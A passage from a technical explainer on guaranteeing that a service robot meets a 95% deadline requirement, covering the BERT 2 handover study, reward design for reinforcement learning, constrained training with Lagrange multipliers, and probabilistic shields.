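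In the pole task, König and colleagues found a policy with a nearly perfect average score that failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. Because of such cases, they reject probabilistic guarantees in safety-critical uses. That standard is too strict for the cup deadline but would suit the rule about slowing down near a hand.

### When the probabilities come from data

The numbers in the cup example are invented. A real team would have to estimate them, for example by having the robot make 100 careful attempts and counting the offers. Small errors in these estimates can change whether the calculated success probability reaches 0.95. With three careful attempts and a quick one, that probability is 1 − 0.3 × (1 − c)³, where c is the chance that a careful attempt succeeds. If c is 0.45 instead of 0.5, the probability is just above 0.95, but if c is 0.44, it is only 0.947. A robot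 whose true c is 0.44 could easily succeed in 50 of 100 attempts by luck, and its designers would then calculate a success probability of 0.9625.

The recursion also assumes that earlier failures don't change an attempt's chance of success. Suppose the careful attempt succeeds half the time on average, but only because it never works on a fifth of the cups and works with probability 0.625 on the rest. A robot that is always careful then succeeds within four attempts with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.375⁴) ≈ 0.78, whereas the recursion gives 0.9375. Including the type of cup in the state corrects this. A team that averaged over all its attempts would not notice the difference until it tested whole episodes.

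When a robot moves continuously, engineers can't count outcomes for each state, because the robot is never in exactly the same state twice. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, instead train a network to predict the next state. They then run the policy 1,000 times and record how far the predictions differ from the actual states. From these errors they calculate a margin for each time step, wide enough that a new run should stay within the margins at every step with probability at least 1 − α. This technique, called conformal prediction, doesn't require any particular form of dynamics. Finally, they predict runs from N new starting states, widen every predicted state by its margin, and calculate the share v of runs in which no widened state touches the unsafe region.

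Their lower bound on the probability of staying safe is

(v − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ),

where δ allows for an unlucky sample of starting states. In the experiments, N was 2,000, α was 0.1 and δ was 0.05. Even if every run passes, so that v = 1, the bound is only about 0.83. A perfect cup robot could not demonstrate 0.95 with these settings. With N = 20,000, α = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the bound could reach 0.959, but the smaller α requires wider margins, and wider margins make more runs fail the check.

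The proof also assumes the margins are reliable for each starting state separately. Conformal prediction normally guarantees this only on average over all starting states, so the margins may be too narrow for a hard case such as the cup behind the kettle. The errors depend on how the robot moves, so the team has to measure them again whenever the policy changes.

Ma and colleagues used the method to show that simulated drones, carts and vehicles stay out of unsafe states, not that they arrive anywhere on time. Proving that a deadline is met would require showing that the whole widened region lies within the person's reach at some step up to 300. That seems possible in principle, but the guarantees for their pole-balancing policy were useful for about 50 steps, and those for policies from competing methods for no more than 20.

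### The BERT 2 handover study

An early study, *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016), compared a model's success probability with the results of a real robot handing things to people. The robot, BERT 2, was a humanoid upper body meant to help a person assemble a table. It picked up an object, held it out and announced that it was ready. The person then looked at the object and pulled on it gently. BERT 2 was supposed to let go only if its sensors confirmed that the person was looking at the object, had a hand on it and was pulling on it.

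The requirement had two versions. At least 95% of handovers had to succeed in a hypothetical factory, and at least 60% in a research laboratory. Webster and colleagues wrote a PRISM model of about 300 lines, with time in tenths of a second and a limit of 100 seconds. They assumed that the person always behaved correctly and, having no measurements, that each sensor was right 95% of the time. The model's success probability was over 99.999%, so BERT 2 appeared to meet both versions easily.

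They then ran the robot's real control software in a simulator, and only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. In the failures, the object often slipped out of the robot's hand before the person could take it. The PRISM model had no such event, so its grip failure rate was zero. The simulator overestimated the rate, since the real robot lost its grip only three times when it picked up and carried the object 100 times.

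Ten volunteers then took part, eight of whom had experience in robotics. Each practised until three handovers in a row succeeded, then did ten recorded handovers. Of these 100 handovers, 88 succeeded. The robot lost its grip in two, failed to detect the person's pull in seven, and misjudged the position of the hand in three. Four volunteers had no failures, while one had four in ten, so the average again does not show the differences between people.

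Webster and colleagues used these results to correct the simulator. They gave the object and the robot's joints more realistic physical properties, made the motion tracking occasionally lose the object, and let the simulated person pull more gently. In 500 new simulations, 439 handovers (87.8%) succeeded. In one new failure, the robot's movement planner didn't respond in time and the control software crashed.

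Correcting the PRISM model took several steps:

| Change to the model | Success probability |
|---|---|
| Original model, with assumed sensor errors | over 99.999% |
| Measured sensor errors, applied to each reading | over 99.999% |
| Measured sensor errors, applied once per handover | 90.0% |
| Grip failures added, at 2% | 88.2% |
| Planner crashes added, at 0.2% | 88.0% |

The measured error rates made no difference at first because the model applied them to each reading. In the model, a robot that missed the person's pull took another reading, with an independent chance of being right. With three sensors that are each right 95% of the time, all three are right in about 86% of rounds, and the chance that none of six independent rounds succeeds is below 1 in 100,000. But in the real trials, a person who pulled too gently usually kept pulling too gently, and the measured 7% was the share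 of whole handovers in which the sensor failed. When the model was changed to allow only one reading per handover, the calculated success probability dropped by ten percentage points. Grip failures, which had seemed the more obvious omission, accounted for less than two percentage points.

The cup robot's model would contain the same mistake if it treated each of 300 control steps as an independent chance for the camera to recognize the blue cup.

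Webster and colleagues concluded that BERT 2 met the 60% requirement but not the 95% one, and they argued that the agreement between the three methods increases confidence in the result. The agreement seems to be weaker evidence than they suggested. Apart from rounding, the final PRISM figure is the product of four numbers: 0.929 for the pull sensor, 0.969 for the hand position, 0.98 for the grip and 0.998 for the planner. The first three came from the same 100 trials that gave 88%, so the model could hardly have produced a different result. They had also tuned the simulator to those trials. The evidence for 88% is still the 100 trials, and a statistical analysis is needed to determine how precisely they estimate the true rate. The earlier disagreements between the methods were more useful, because they exposed the missing grip failures and the wrong treatment of sensor errors.

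The corrected model can be used to estimate how much specific improvements would help. If better sensing eliminated the missed pulls, the success probability would rise from 0.880 to about 0.948, still just short of 95%. Fixing the grip alone would raise it to only 0.898. PRISM produces such estimates quickly, since it needed about 40 seconds to build the model and a fraction of a second to check it. At 69 seconds per handover, the 500 simulations required nearly ten hours of computing.

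The study also shows how one English requirement can be tested as different conditions. "If the human is ready, the robot shall hand over the object" held in all 446 simulations in which it applied, but in only 88 of 98 trials with people. In the simulation's monitor, "ready" meant that the sensors reported the person as ready, so a sensor error could never count as a failure. The observers in the trials judged readiness by watching the person.

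Another requirement was a deadline much like the cup robot's. BERT 2 had to reach a decision within a set time, and after asking the robot's users, Webster and colleagues set the limit at 2 seconds. In the notation used for the cup, with steps of 0.1 seconds, their formula amounts to

G(sensors_ok → F≤20 release_attempt).

The clock starts when all three sensors have confirmed that the person is ready, and it stops when the robot tries to let go, whether or not the handover succeeds. A separate timer in the PRISM model counts tenths of a second. The formula covers only decisions to let go. It is vacuously true if the sensors never confirm that the person is ready, no matter how long the person pulls on the item.

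The formula also misses the crash, which was the only violation of this requirement in 500 simulation runs. In the corrected PRISM model, the crash happens before the robot picks anything up, so *sensors_ok* never becomes true and the formula counts the episode as a success. If the clock had started when the person activated the robot, as the cup robot's starts with the request, the formula would have counted the crash as a failure. The limit would then have to be much longer than 2 seconds, because the model allows 26 seconds for the steps from activation to the person's reply.

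## Training an agent to meet the deadline

The backward recursion needs the probability of every outcome. A reinforcement learning algorithm doesn't have these probabilities and learns only from the episodes the robot has run. The engineer therefore has to express the requirement through the robot's observations and rewards. If both are right, the policy with the highest average reward also has the highest success probability. Small mistakes in either can lower the success probability by more than the permitted 5%.

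### A countdown as input and one point for success

The quick-or-careful robot can reach 0.95 only if its choices depend on the time left before the deadline. The network therefore receives the monitor's state, including the countdown, along with the joint angles and camera images. It also receives the time left in the episode, because that affects how many more requests may come.

The result is a product MDP, whose states are pairs of a robot state s and a monitor state q. When an action takes the robot to s′, the monitor reads the propositions that are true there, L(s′), and moves to the state δ(q, L(s′)) given by its own transition rule. The probabilities are

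P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Model checking uses the same pairs, but learning doesn't require listing them. A program runs the monitor alongside the simulator and passes the monitor's current state to the network.

The robot earns 1 point at the end of the episode if the monitor is idle and 0 otherwise, so its average reward equals the probability of success.

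Training works best with two monitors. The one that feeds the network should use the robot's sensors, because those are all it will have in service. The one that determines the reward should use the simulator's record of what happened. If the speech recognizer misses a request, the first monitor stays idle while the second starts counting, and the robot loses its point. With a single sensor-based monitor, the missed request would count as a success.

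Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning*, trained simulated robots on such a product of task and timed automaton. In their hardest timed test, a robot on a grid of 100 squares had to visit one square between steps 10 and 15 and another between steps 25 and 30. Each move went sideways with probability 0.2, and each position reading was wrong with probability 0.1. The robot earned 100 points for making both visits on time and nothing otherwise. The trained policy succeeded in about 90% of runs, which is too low for the cup robot's requirement. Without knowing the highest success probability achievable on the same grid, we can't tell whether the learning or the task itself limited the result.

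In a second test, which is closer to service work, a robot had to fetch documents from a printer room and take them to an office. However, the formula only required that the visits not come before steps 5 and 10, so a robot that arrived an hour late would have satisfied it. Wang and colleagues also measured all time windows on one clock, which wouldn't work for the cup robot because each of its countdowns starts at a different request.

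### How discounting changes the best policy

Most reinforcement learning algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives n steps from now by γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. Discounting keeps the total reward finite in tasks that never end and often makes learning more stable, but it can be a serious mistake when the agent has to meet a deadline.

Suppose γ is 0.997 per control step and the robot earns its point at the moment of the offer. An attempt lasts 75 steps, and 0.997⁷⁵ is about 0.8, so each further attempt reduces the point by about a fifth. Being careful is better without discounting when the value of another try exceeds two thirds, but with discounting, 0.8 times that value has to exceed two thirds. With one, two or three attempts remaining after the current one, the discounted value is 0.560, 0.650 or 0.664. All three are below two thirds, so the robot is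 quick every time and its success probability falls to 0.8736.

| Discount per control step | Discount per attempt | Best policy under this discount | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | careful three times, then quick | 0.9625 |
| 0.9995 | 0.96 | careful three times, then quick | 0.9625 |
| 0.998 | 0.86 | careful twice, then quick twice | 0.9600 |
| 0.997 | 0.80 | always quick | 0.8736 |
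| 0.99 | 0.47 | always quick | 0.8736 |

Lowering the discount factor from 0.998 to 0.997 makes a robot that met the requirement miss it badly. The training curve doesn't show this failure, because the discounted reward is at its maximum. Engineers should therefore also plot the share of episodes that succeed.

The simplest remedy is to set γ to 1, which is safe because every episode ends and the total reward can't exceed 1. If the algorithm requires a discount, the robot can receive its point when the 30 seconds are up, whether it made the offer after 8 seconds or 29. The reward for every success then shrinks by the same factor, 0.997³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.41, so discounting doesn't change the ranking of policies.

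### When the first point never comes

An untrained robot moves almost at random, so it may rarely receive a reward, a problem known as sparse reward. If it offered the right cup in one episode out of 100,000, at two minutes per episode, a real robot would need 139 days on average to receive its first reward. A simulator runs faster, but until that first reward every policy scores zero and the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them.

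One remedy for sparse reward is to relabel failed episodes. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) give the network its current target as an input. After a failed episode, the algorithm relabels the episode as if the target had been a place the robot reached. If a robot that was meant to bring a person a cup carried it to the sink instead, it would learn from that episode how to carry a cup to the sink, which helps it to carry one to a person. They tested this on a simulated moving point, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot, which had to visit places in a given order or avoid forbidden areas. With relabelling, 91.5% of the test runs succeeded, compared with 12.9% without it. They also trained a robot arm to reach three points in a storage cabinet without touching the wall or the table. It succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and the same policy then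 worked on a real arm. These results support relabelling as a remedy for sparse reward, but they don't test timing, because none of the tasks had a deadline.

A program can also relabel the countdown and reuse each recorded movement, because the arm moves in the same way whether 200 readings are left or 50. An offer after 41 seconds earned no reward, but it becomes a success if the program records the request as coming 15 seconds later. This assumes that the person's behaviour doesn't depend on how long they have waited. It also requires an algorithm, such as Q-learning, that can learn from actions its current policy wouldn't choose. Relabelling the countdown probably isn't enough by itself. Manganaris and colleagues included a method built on this kind of reuse in their comparison, and its success rate exceeded 4% in only one of 15 tests.

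Another remedy is reward shaping, which rewards the robot for progress. The deadline monitor's countdown shows how much time is left but not whether the robot has the cup, so the engineer has to add a stage for *holding*. If the robot simply earned half a point for each grasp, it could keep grasping the cup and putting it down, and three grasps would earn more than offering the cup.

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, prevents this. Each state gets a potential Φ, for example 0.5 while the robot holds the requested cup and 0 otherwise, and each step adds the change Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, or γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with a discount factor γ. The robot gains half a point when it grasps the cup and loses the half point when it puts the cup down or hands it over, or when the episode ends. A successful episode still totals 1 and a failed one 0, so the best policy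 stays the same, but the robot learns much sooner that grasping is useful.

### Robustness as a reward

Shaping requires the engineer to invent a potential, whereas an STL formula already contains a measure of how close the robot came. The robustness of an inequality such as 0.4 − d ≥ 0 is its left-hand side. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger, "always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum. For "the cup is within reach at some moment in the next 30 seconds", the robustness is

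ρ = max (0.4 − dₜ), taken over all steps t from 0 to 300.

If the cup must stay within reach for a full second, it becomes

ρ = max over t from 0 to 290 of [ min over u from t to t + 10 of (0.4 − dᵤ) ].

The value is positive if the episode satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. A robot that gets the cup no closer than 0.9 metres scores −0.5. If it gets the cup to 0.7 metres in the next episode, it scores −0.3, so the algorithm can detect an improvement before the first success.

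*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) compared this reward with one given only for satisfying the formula. In simulation, a robot moved between regions of a plane with some randomness in its direction. In the first task, it had to reach a blue region within 20 time units and then not revisit one for a short while. After 300 training episodes, both policies succeeded in all 500 test runs. In the second task, it had to enter both a blue and a green region in every 4 time units, over a span of 12. After 1,200 episodes, the policy trained on robustness always succeeded and the one trained on plain success never did. The latter got no reward for a near miss, so it was searching at random.

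Jones and colleagues had their learner observe the robot's last few positions instead of using a monitor. Those positions were enough to evaluate the inner part of the formula. This works for a window of 4 steps, but a robot with 100 possible positions has 100³⁰⁰ possible histories over 300 steps. The countdown monitor replaces these histories with 302 states.

A year later, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, used robustness as the reward to train a real robot, a Baxter, to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The formula required the arm never to hit the table or the toaster and eventually to reach the slot, with the gripper closed until then and open afterwards. The robot set seven joint speeds and a gripper position 20 times a second. It trained for 80 rounds of ten episodes of about 6 seconds each, or roughly 80 minutes of movement. Li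 and colleagues removed the toaster during training, so that a collision lowered the reward but broke nothing.

The resulting policy placed the bread correctly in 10 out of 10 trials. A policy trained on a hand-written reward, with weights for distance and gripper position, never learned when to open the gripper. Ten trials are few, since a robot that succeeds three times in four would get all ten right in about one in 18 sets of ten trials. The formula had no time limit, so the episode's length set the deadline.

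Li and colleagues warn that robustness depends on the units. Their gripper's position ran from 0 to 100 and their distances were in metres, so they had to rescale them by hand. The cup formula has the same problem. It requires both 0.4 − d ≥ 0 and h − 0.5 ≥ 0, where h is 1 if the gripper holds the cup and 0 if not. If the cup is 1.2 metres from the person, the smaller of the two values is min(−0.8, −0.5) = −0.8 before the grasp and min(−0.8, 0.5) = −0.8 after it. The robot therefore gets no extra reward for picking up the cup, even though it can't succeed without doing so. If the engineer multiplies the second condition by four, the grasp raises the value from −2 to −0.8. This lets the robot learn from the grasp without changing which episodes satisfy the formula.

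Even with suitable units, the policy with the highest average robustness may not have the highest success probability. Suppose one policy always stops the cup at 0.38 metres, so it always succeeds, with a robustness of 0.02. Another brings the cup to 0.1 metres in 90% of episodes, for a robustness of 0.3, and drops it at 0.9 metres in the other 10%, for a robustness of −0.5. Its average robustness is 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.22. Training to maximise average robustness would favour the second policy, although it misses twice as many deadlines as the requirement allows. Bringing the cup closer than the person needs raises the average and can offset the effect of failures on it.

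Jones and colleagues argue that maximizing average robustness also maximizes the success probability for "eventually" formulas, provided that states nearer to satisfying the formula tend to have higher robustness. This doesn't seem to hold in general, because in the last step they raise the success probability while holding fixed how deep inside the target region successful runs end. Real policies can differ in both, as these two do. It seems best to use robustness early in training, when successes are rare, and then switch to the one-point reward. The engineer should choose the final network by its share of successful episodes.

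In *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) measure the robot's spare time as temporal robustness, the longest delay an episode can suffer and still satisfy the formula. An offer after 24 seconds has a temporal robustness of 6 seconds. One of their two objectives is to maximize the probability that temporal robustness reaches a chosen minimum.

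In the quick-or-careful example, requiring a margin of at least 7.5 seconds shortens the deadline from four attempts to three. The best policy is then careful twice and quick afterwards. It makes an offer within 22.5 seconds with probability 0.925, compared with 0.875 for the policy that is careful three times. Its probability of meeting the 30-second deadline is only slightly lower, at 0.96 instead of 0.9625. If a real attempt might take a little longer than the model assumes, this looks like a good trade-off.

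Wang and colleagues replace the maximum over time with a sum of exponentials, which gives each step its own share of the reward and lets them use ordinary Q-learning. As a side effect, every step at which the condition holds adds to the sum, so a robot that holds the cup out for ten steps in half its episodes collects more reward than one that holds it out for a single step in every episode.

### Shaping that doesn't favour speed

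Both distance rewards and discounting tend to favour fast policies. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, designed a shaped reward that values all punctual episodes equally. Until the system reaches its target, each step costs an amount that depends on the remaining distance. Reaching the target in time earns 10 points, and over the remaining steps the system gets back everything it has lost so far. If it has lost 6 points on the way, it gets 10 on arrival and 6 afterwards. An episode that misses the deadline totals −10. The expected total is therefore

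10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

which rises with the success probability p and depends on nothing else. This holds only without a discount, since a discount would make the later repayments worth less than the earlier costs.

The repayments depend on the past, so the state has to include more than the system's position. Liu and colleagues add the remaining time, a record of earlier rewards and a flag for whether the system has reached the target. They call the result an R-MDP. The record has one entry for every step up to the deadline, but the repayments use only the sum of the entries, so a single number would probably be enough.

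The reward was tested on a simulated electric motor that had to turn to a given angle and on a simulated body, such as a satellite, that had to reach a given orientation. Both also had to avoid an unsafe region. The table shows the share of test runs in which the motor or body reached its target before the deadline and avoided the unsafe region.

| System | Deadline in steps | Deadline reward | STL robustness | Distance |
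|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 15 | 86.5% | 76.1% | 5.9% |
| Motor | 20 | 96.7% | 94.8% | 9.4% |
| Motor | 30 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 16.0% |
| Orientation | 15 | 62.7% | 54.0% | 7.0% |
| Orientation | 20 | 81.0% | 70.4% | 7.9% |
| Orientation | 30 | 97.2% | 93.8% | 9.0% |

The new reward did best throughout, and its lead over STL robustness was largest at the shorter deadlines. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the way the other rewards encourage speed. That explanation is doubtful here, because they define the systems without randomness and prove that in such systems the fastest policy meets every deadline that any policy can meet. Encouraging speed does harm when rushing is risky, as it is when the cup robot grabs without looking for the handle. The new reward's advantage may instead come from including the remaining time in the state, or from the reward being easier to learn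 from. The table also doesn't report the spread across repeated training runs, and some starting positions may be too far away for any policy to succeed in 15 steps.

Liu and colleagues treat a collision and a missed deadline as equally bad, which wouldn't suit the cup robot because its threshold is far stricter for collisions than for missed deadlines.

### Keeping misses below 5% while improving something else

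Once the robot meets the requirement, its designers may care more about shorter waits or gentler movements than about raising the success probability further. They could add a second term to the reward. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 grid tests, each move subtracted 5 points and an on-time visit added 100. The robot took shorter routes and still arrived on time. But if a visit had needed more than 20 moves, the robot would have scored higher by standing still. With such a penalty, the success probability depends on the relative sizes of the two terms.

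The constrained form states the balance directly: maximize the second reward, subject to a miss probability of at most 0.05. The designers define a cost that is 1 when the monitor enters the state "violated" and 0 at every other step. An episode can enter that state only once, so, if the episode records every request's full window, the expected cost is the miss probability. A common way to solve such a problem uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, a penalty for each miss that the algorithm adjusts during training:

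1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Train the policy on the second reward minus λ for every missed deadline.
3. Run a batch of episodes and measure the share of misses, m.
4. Replace λ with λ + η(m − 0.05), or with 0 if that is negative, where η sets how fast the penalty changes.
5. Return to step 2.

The penalty, λ, rises when the robot misses too many deadlines and falls when it misses very few. Suppose the designers of the quick-or-careful robot want to minimize the average wait, counting a missed deadline as a 30-second wait. The best policy then depends on λ, which is measured in seconds of waiting per miss.

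| λ | Best policy | Success probability | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 17 | always quick | 0.8736 | 11.9 s |
| 17 to 27 | careful once, then quick | 0.9340 | 13.0 s |
| 27 to 150 | careful twice, then quick | 0.9600 | 13.7 s |
| above 150 | careful three times, then quick | 0.9625 | 14.1 s |

With η = 100, the robot is always quick at first and misses 12.6% of its deadlines, so λ rises by 7.6 per round. After three rounds, λ is 22.9 and the robot is careful on its first attempt. It still misses 6.6%, so λ keeps rising, but more slowly, until it passes 27.4. The robot is then careful twice and misses 4%, so λ falls. Training then alternates between these two policies, because no fixed sequence of attempts is best at exactly 0.95.

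The final network may therefore be the one that misses 6.6% of deadlines. Engineers can avoid this by aiming for 4% instead of 5% and by choosing among saved networks according to their measured miss rates. The constraint also does not cover the early rounds of training, when the robot misses far too many deadlines.

As the alternation suggests, the best policy under a constraint on an average may have to choose at random. Suppose the designers have only two finished policies, "always quick" and "careful three times". If the robot uses the first in about 14% of episodes and the second in the rest, its success probability is 0.1406 × 0.8736 + 0.8594 × 0.9625 = 0.95. The average wait is 13.8 seconds, compared with 14.1 for the second policy alone. No other mixture of the two is faster and still meets the requirement.

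If the robot can use any sequence of attempts, this mixture is a poor choice, because being careful twice is both faster and more reliable. The best solution is still random, though. The robot is careful on its first attempt. If that fails, it is quick on the second with probability 0.385 and careful otherwise. From the third attempt on, it is always quick. It then meets the deadline with probability exactly 0.95, and the average wait is 13.4 seconds.

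Such a policy satisfies the formula, but it is hard to defend to the person waiting. The 14% mixture deliberately makes the robot late as often as the formula permits. At 20 drinks a day, it saves about 6 seconds of waiting daily and causes one more late drink every four days. Tossing the coin before each episode gives everyone the same chance of a late drink. If instead 14% of the robots in a fleet were always quick, the fleet would meet the average, but some households would have a robot that misses one deadline in eight. A success probability of exactly 0.95 also leaves no room for errors in the model. For the cup robot, the fixed policy that is careful twice seems clearly better. It takes 0.3 seconds longer per drink than the best random policy and keeps a margin of one percentage point. Randomizing makes more sense when the fixed policies have very different failure rates, for example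 when one misses 1% of deadlines and the next misses 20%.

Manganaris and colleagues handle constraints differently, with a second network that predicts the smallest safety margin in the rest of the episode. The robot takes the action with the highest expected reward among those whose predicted margin is positive. When they used a sum of penalties instead of the smallest margin, the success rate on tasks with forbidden areas fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. That result may not carry over to the deadline, since a robot can be penalized for every step inside a forbidden area but only once for a missed deadline. The smallest margin suits rules that tolerate no violation, such as slowing down near a detected hand. It doesn't express a 5% limit on violations, because a predicted margin is an average. If 90% of episodes have a margin of 0.1 and 10% have one of −0.5, the average is 0.04, which is positive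 although one episode in ten violates the rule.

### What a finite number of episodes can guarantee

Many learning algorithms come with a proof that they converge to the best policy. Jones and Manganaris both give such proofs, but the proofs only cover what happens as the number of updates grows without limit. Jones's algorithm had such a proof, yet the policy it trained in the second task had never succeeded after 1,200 episodes. An engineer would rather know how many episodes are enough, but for requirements without a time limit there is in general no such number.

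Suppose a robot has to carry a cup forever without spilling and can choose between two grips. One never slips, so it succeeds with probability 1. The other has a tiny probability of slipping at each step, so it is certain to slip eventually and succeeds with probability 0. If the bad grip slips once in a million steps and the robot tries each grip for 10,000 steps, it will probably see no slips, and the algorithm then has no basis for choosing between the grips. A million steps of practice would help with this grip but not with one that slips once in a billion. Whatever number of steps the engineer fixes beforehand, there is a grip that will eventually slip but probably won't during practice.

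A deadline removes the difficulty, because events too rare to appear in a long training run are also too rare to change the result much. For example, a grip that slips once in a million steps lowers the probability of success over 300 steps by at most 0.0003, so a wrong guess about whether it can slip hardly matters. This reasoning applies to the deadline formula when it is evaluated over episodes of limited length. A requirement with no time limit becomes learnable if the engineer knows, for example, that any grip that can slip does so at least once in 1,000 steps on average. About 3,000 steps without a slip would then be convincing evidence that the grip cannot slip.

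For a bounded task, Liu and colleagues derive a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. If training brings the expected reward within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ, it also brings the success probability within ε/20 of the best possible, because the rewards for success and failure differ by 20 points. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of training runs should end with a policy whose success probability is no more than five percentage points below the best. They use a learning algorithm whose sample requirement grows only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the state space.

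They checked it on a simplified version of the motor, with six possible commands and a deadline of 100 steps. The success rate over 50 starting positions peaked at 98% after the seventh training episode and fluctuated afterwards. Since no policy can exceed 100%, the peak is within the promised five points of the best possible rate. But a single learning curve is weak evidence for a claim about 95% of training runs. For a seven-jointed arm with over a billion positions, a number that is polynomial in the size of the state space can still be too large to be practical.

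The guarantee is also relative to the best policy, whereas the cup robot must reach a fixed probability of 0.95. The best quick-or-careful policy reaches 0.9625, so a loss of five percentage points would leave 0.9125. Keeping the loss to at most 0.0125 requires an ε of 0.25 instead of 1, and correspondingly more training. If the best policy reached only 0.93, no amount of training would be enough, and the engineers would need a better gripper or a longer deadline.

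## Keeping to the requirement during learning and in service

A training run can produce a policy that meets the 95% requirement even if the robot missed most of its deadlines during training. Those misses harm nobody in a simulator, but a robot that keeps learning in someone's kitchen, perhaps to get used to their cups, practises on people who are waiting for a drink. Suppose it serves 50% of requests in time in its first 1,000 episodes and 97% in the next 24,000. The overall share is 95.1%, but at 20 drinks a day, the person gets 500 late drinks in the first 50 days.

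A stricter requirement is that the robot succeed with probability at least 0.95 in every episode, including the first, even when it tries actions only to learn. In the quick-or-careful example, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.9625. If the robot explores by taking the other action one time in ten, the probability falls to 0.9499, just below the requirement. Training with a Lagrange multiplier can't satisfy this requirement, because the penalty rises only after the robot has missed deadlines.

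In *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021) compared the two approaches in simulation. A drone on a grid of 64 squares had to pick up a load, deliver it to either of two places and return to base, with 20 steps for each part. Each move went wrong with probability 0.1. Ordinary Q-learning, with a reward for completing the task, eventually learned it, but only 35.8% of the 400,000 training episodes satisfied the formula. The researchers' method, which had to keep the success probability at 0.7 or more in every episode, raised that share to 85.3%, and the drone also learned to fly over the areas most worth watching.

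### The shield algorithm

A shield sits between the policy and the motors and blocks any action that would leave the robot too unlikely to meet the requirement. The shield needs a model of what each action leads to, even if the learning algorithm doesn't need one.

1. Before learning starts, use backward recursion to calculate Vₙ(s), the best achievable success probability, for every state s and every number n of attempts left.
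2. For each action a, calculate Qₙ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₙ₋₁(s′). This is the success probability if the robot takes a now and acts as reliably as possible afterwards.
3. During an episode, look up these values before each action and block the actions whose value is too low.
4. Let the policy choose among the remaining actions.
5. If none remains, take the action with the highest value.

The last three steps continue in service. They work with any network, because the shield needs to know only which action the network proposes.

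"Too low" still needs a definition, and "below 0.95" doesn't work because it can leave the robot with no allowed action. At the start of an episode with four attempts, a quick attempt has a value of 0.885 and a careful one 0.9625, so the shield blocks only the quick one. The careful attempt fails half the time. The robot then has three attempts left, with values of 0.87 for quick and 0.925 for careful, and the shield blocks both. Yet the robot has made no mistake, because its success probability at the start, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.925 = 0.9625, already included the episodes in which the first attempt fails.

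Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because no fixed threshold both guarantees a success probability of 0.95 and always leaves the robot an action. On the last attempt, the best action has a value of only 0.70, so the threshold must be 0.70 or less for the shield to allow any action. But a threshold that low also lets the robot make a quick attempt every time, and a robot that does so succeeds with probability 0.8736.

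The problem affects a recent method for training under PCTL constraints. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) start from a policy that satisfies the constraint. Their algorithm goes through the states one by one, switching to a more rewarding action if the success probability from that state stays at or above the threshold. It uses the same threshold in every state from which success is possible. Makarova and Abbas argue that the current action always passes this test, but it would not pass after one failed careful attempt. The problem doesn't show up in their test models, which have four and six states, because under the best policies for these models the success probability from each state is either zero or at least the threshold.

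The test can also be too lenient. Suppose the robot drops 5% of cups while grasping them and delivers all the others in time, so its success probability is 0.95. Once it holds a cup, the algorithm may switch to a faster way of carrying that succeeds 95% of the time, because that meets the threshold in the state where the choice arises. The success probability for the whole episode then drops to 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The proof that every update preserves the constraint therefore seems to have a gap.

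### A threshold relative to the best action

One repair is to compare each action with the best one available. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, do this with the probability of failure. If m(a) is the lowest failure probability the robot can still achieve after action a, and m* is the lowest over all actions, their shield permits a when

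δ × m(a) ≤ m*.

With δ = 1 it permits only the best action, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. It always permits the best action, so the robot always has at least one action available.

| Attempts left | m(quick) | m(careful) | Permitted with δ = 0.5 | Permitted with δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.115 | 0.0375 | careful | careful |
| 3 | 0.130 | 0.075 | both | careful |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.150 | both | both |
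| 1 | 0.300 | 0.500 | both | quick |

With δ = 0.5, a policy that learns to keep waits short will be careful once and quick from then on. It succeeds with probability 0.934, although the shield permits every action it takes, because m(a) is based on the most reliable behaviour after a, while the policy keeps choosing slightly riskier actions. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely. With δ = 0.7, every permitted policy succeeds with probability at least 0.96. The value of δ alone doesn't show whether the shield is strict enough, so the engineer has to remove the blocked actions from the model and calculate the lowest remaining success probability with a Pmin query in PRISM.

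Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on simulated fork-lifts in a warehouse. One fork-lift learned to collect packages from the shelves and bring them to the exit while others drove through the same narrow corridors. An episode ended when it had delivered everything or collided. The researchers shielded only its decisions at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. Over 300 training episodes, the share that ended successfully rose with the number of shielded crossings:

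| Crossings shielded | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes | 16% | 31% | 59% | 71% |

The improvement is large, but 29% of episodes still failed with eight shielded crossings, apparently because of collisions. A relative threshold makes the robot safer but does not guarantee a particular failure rate.

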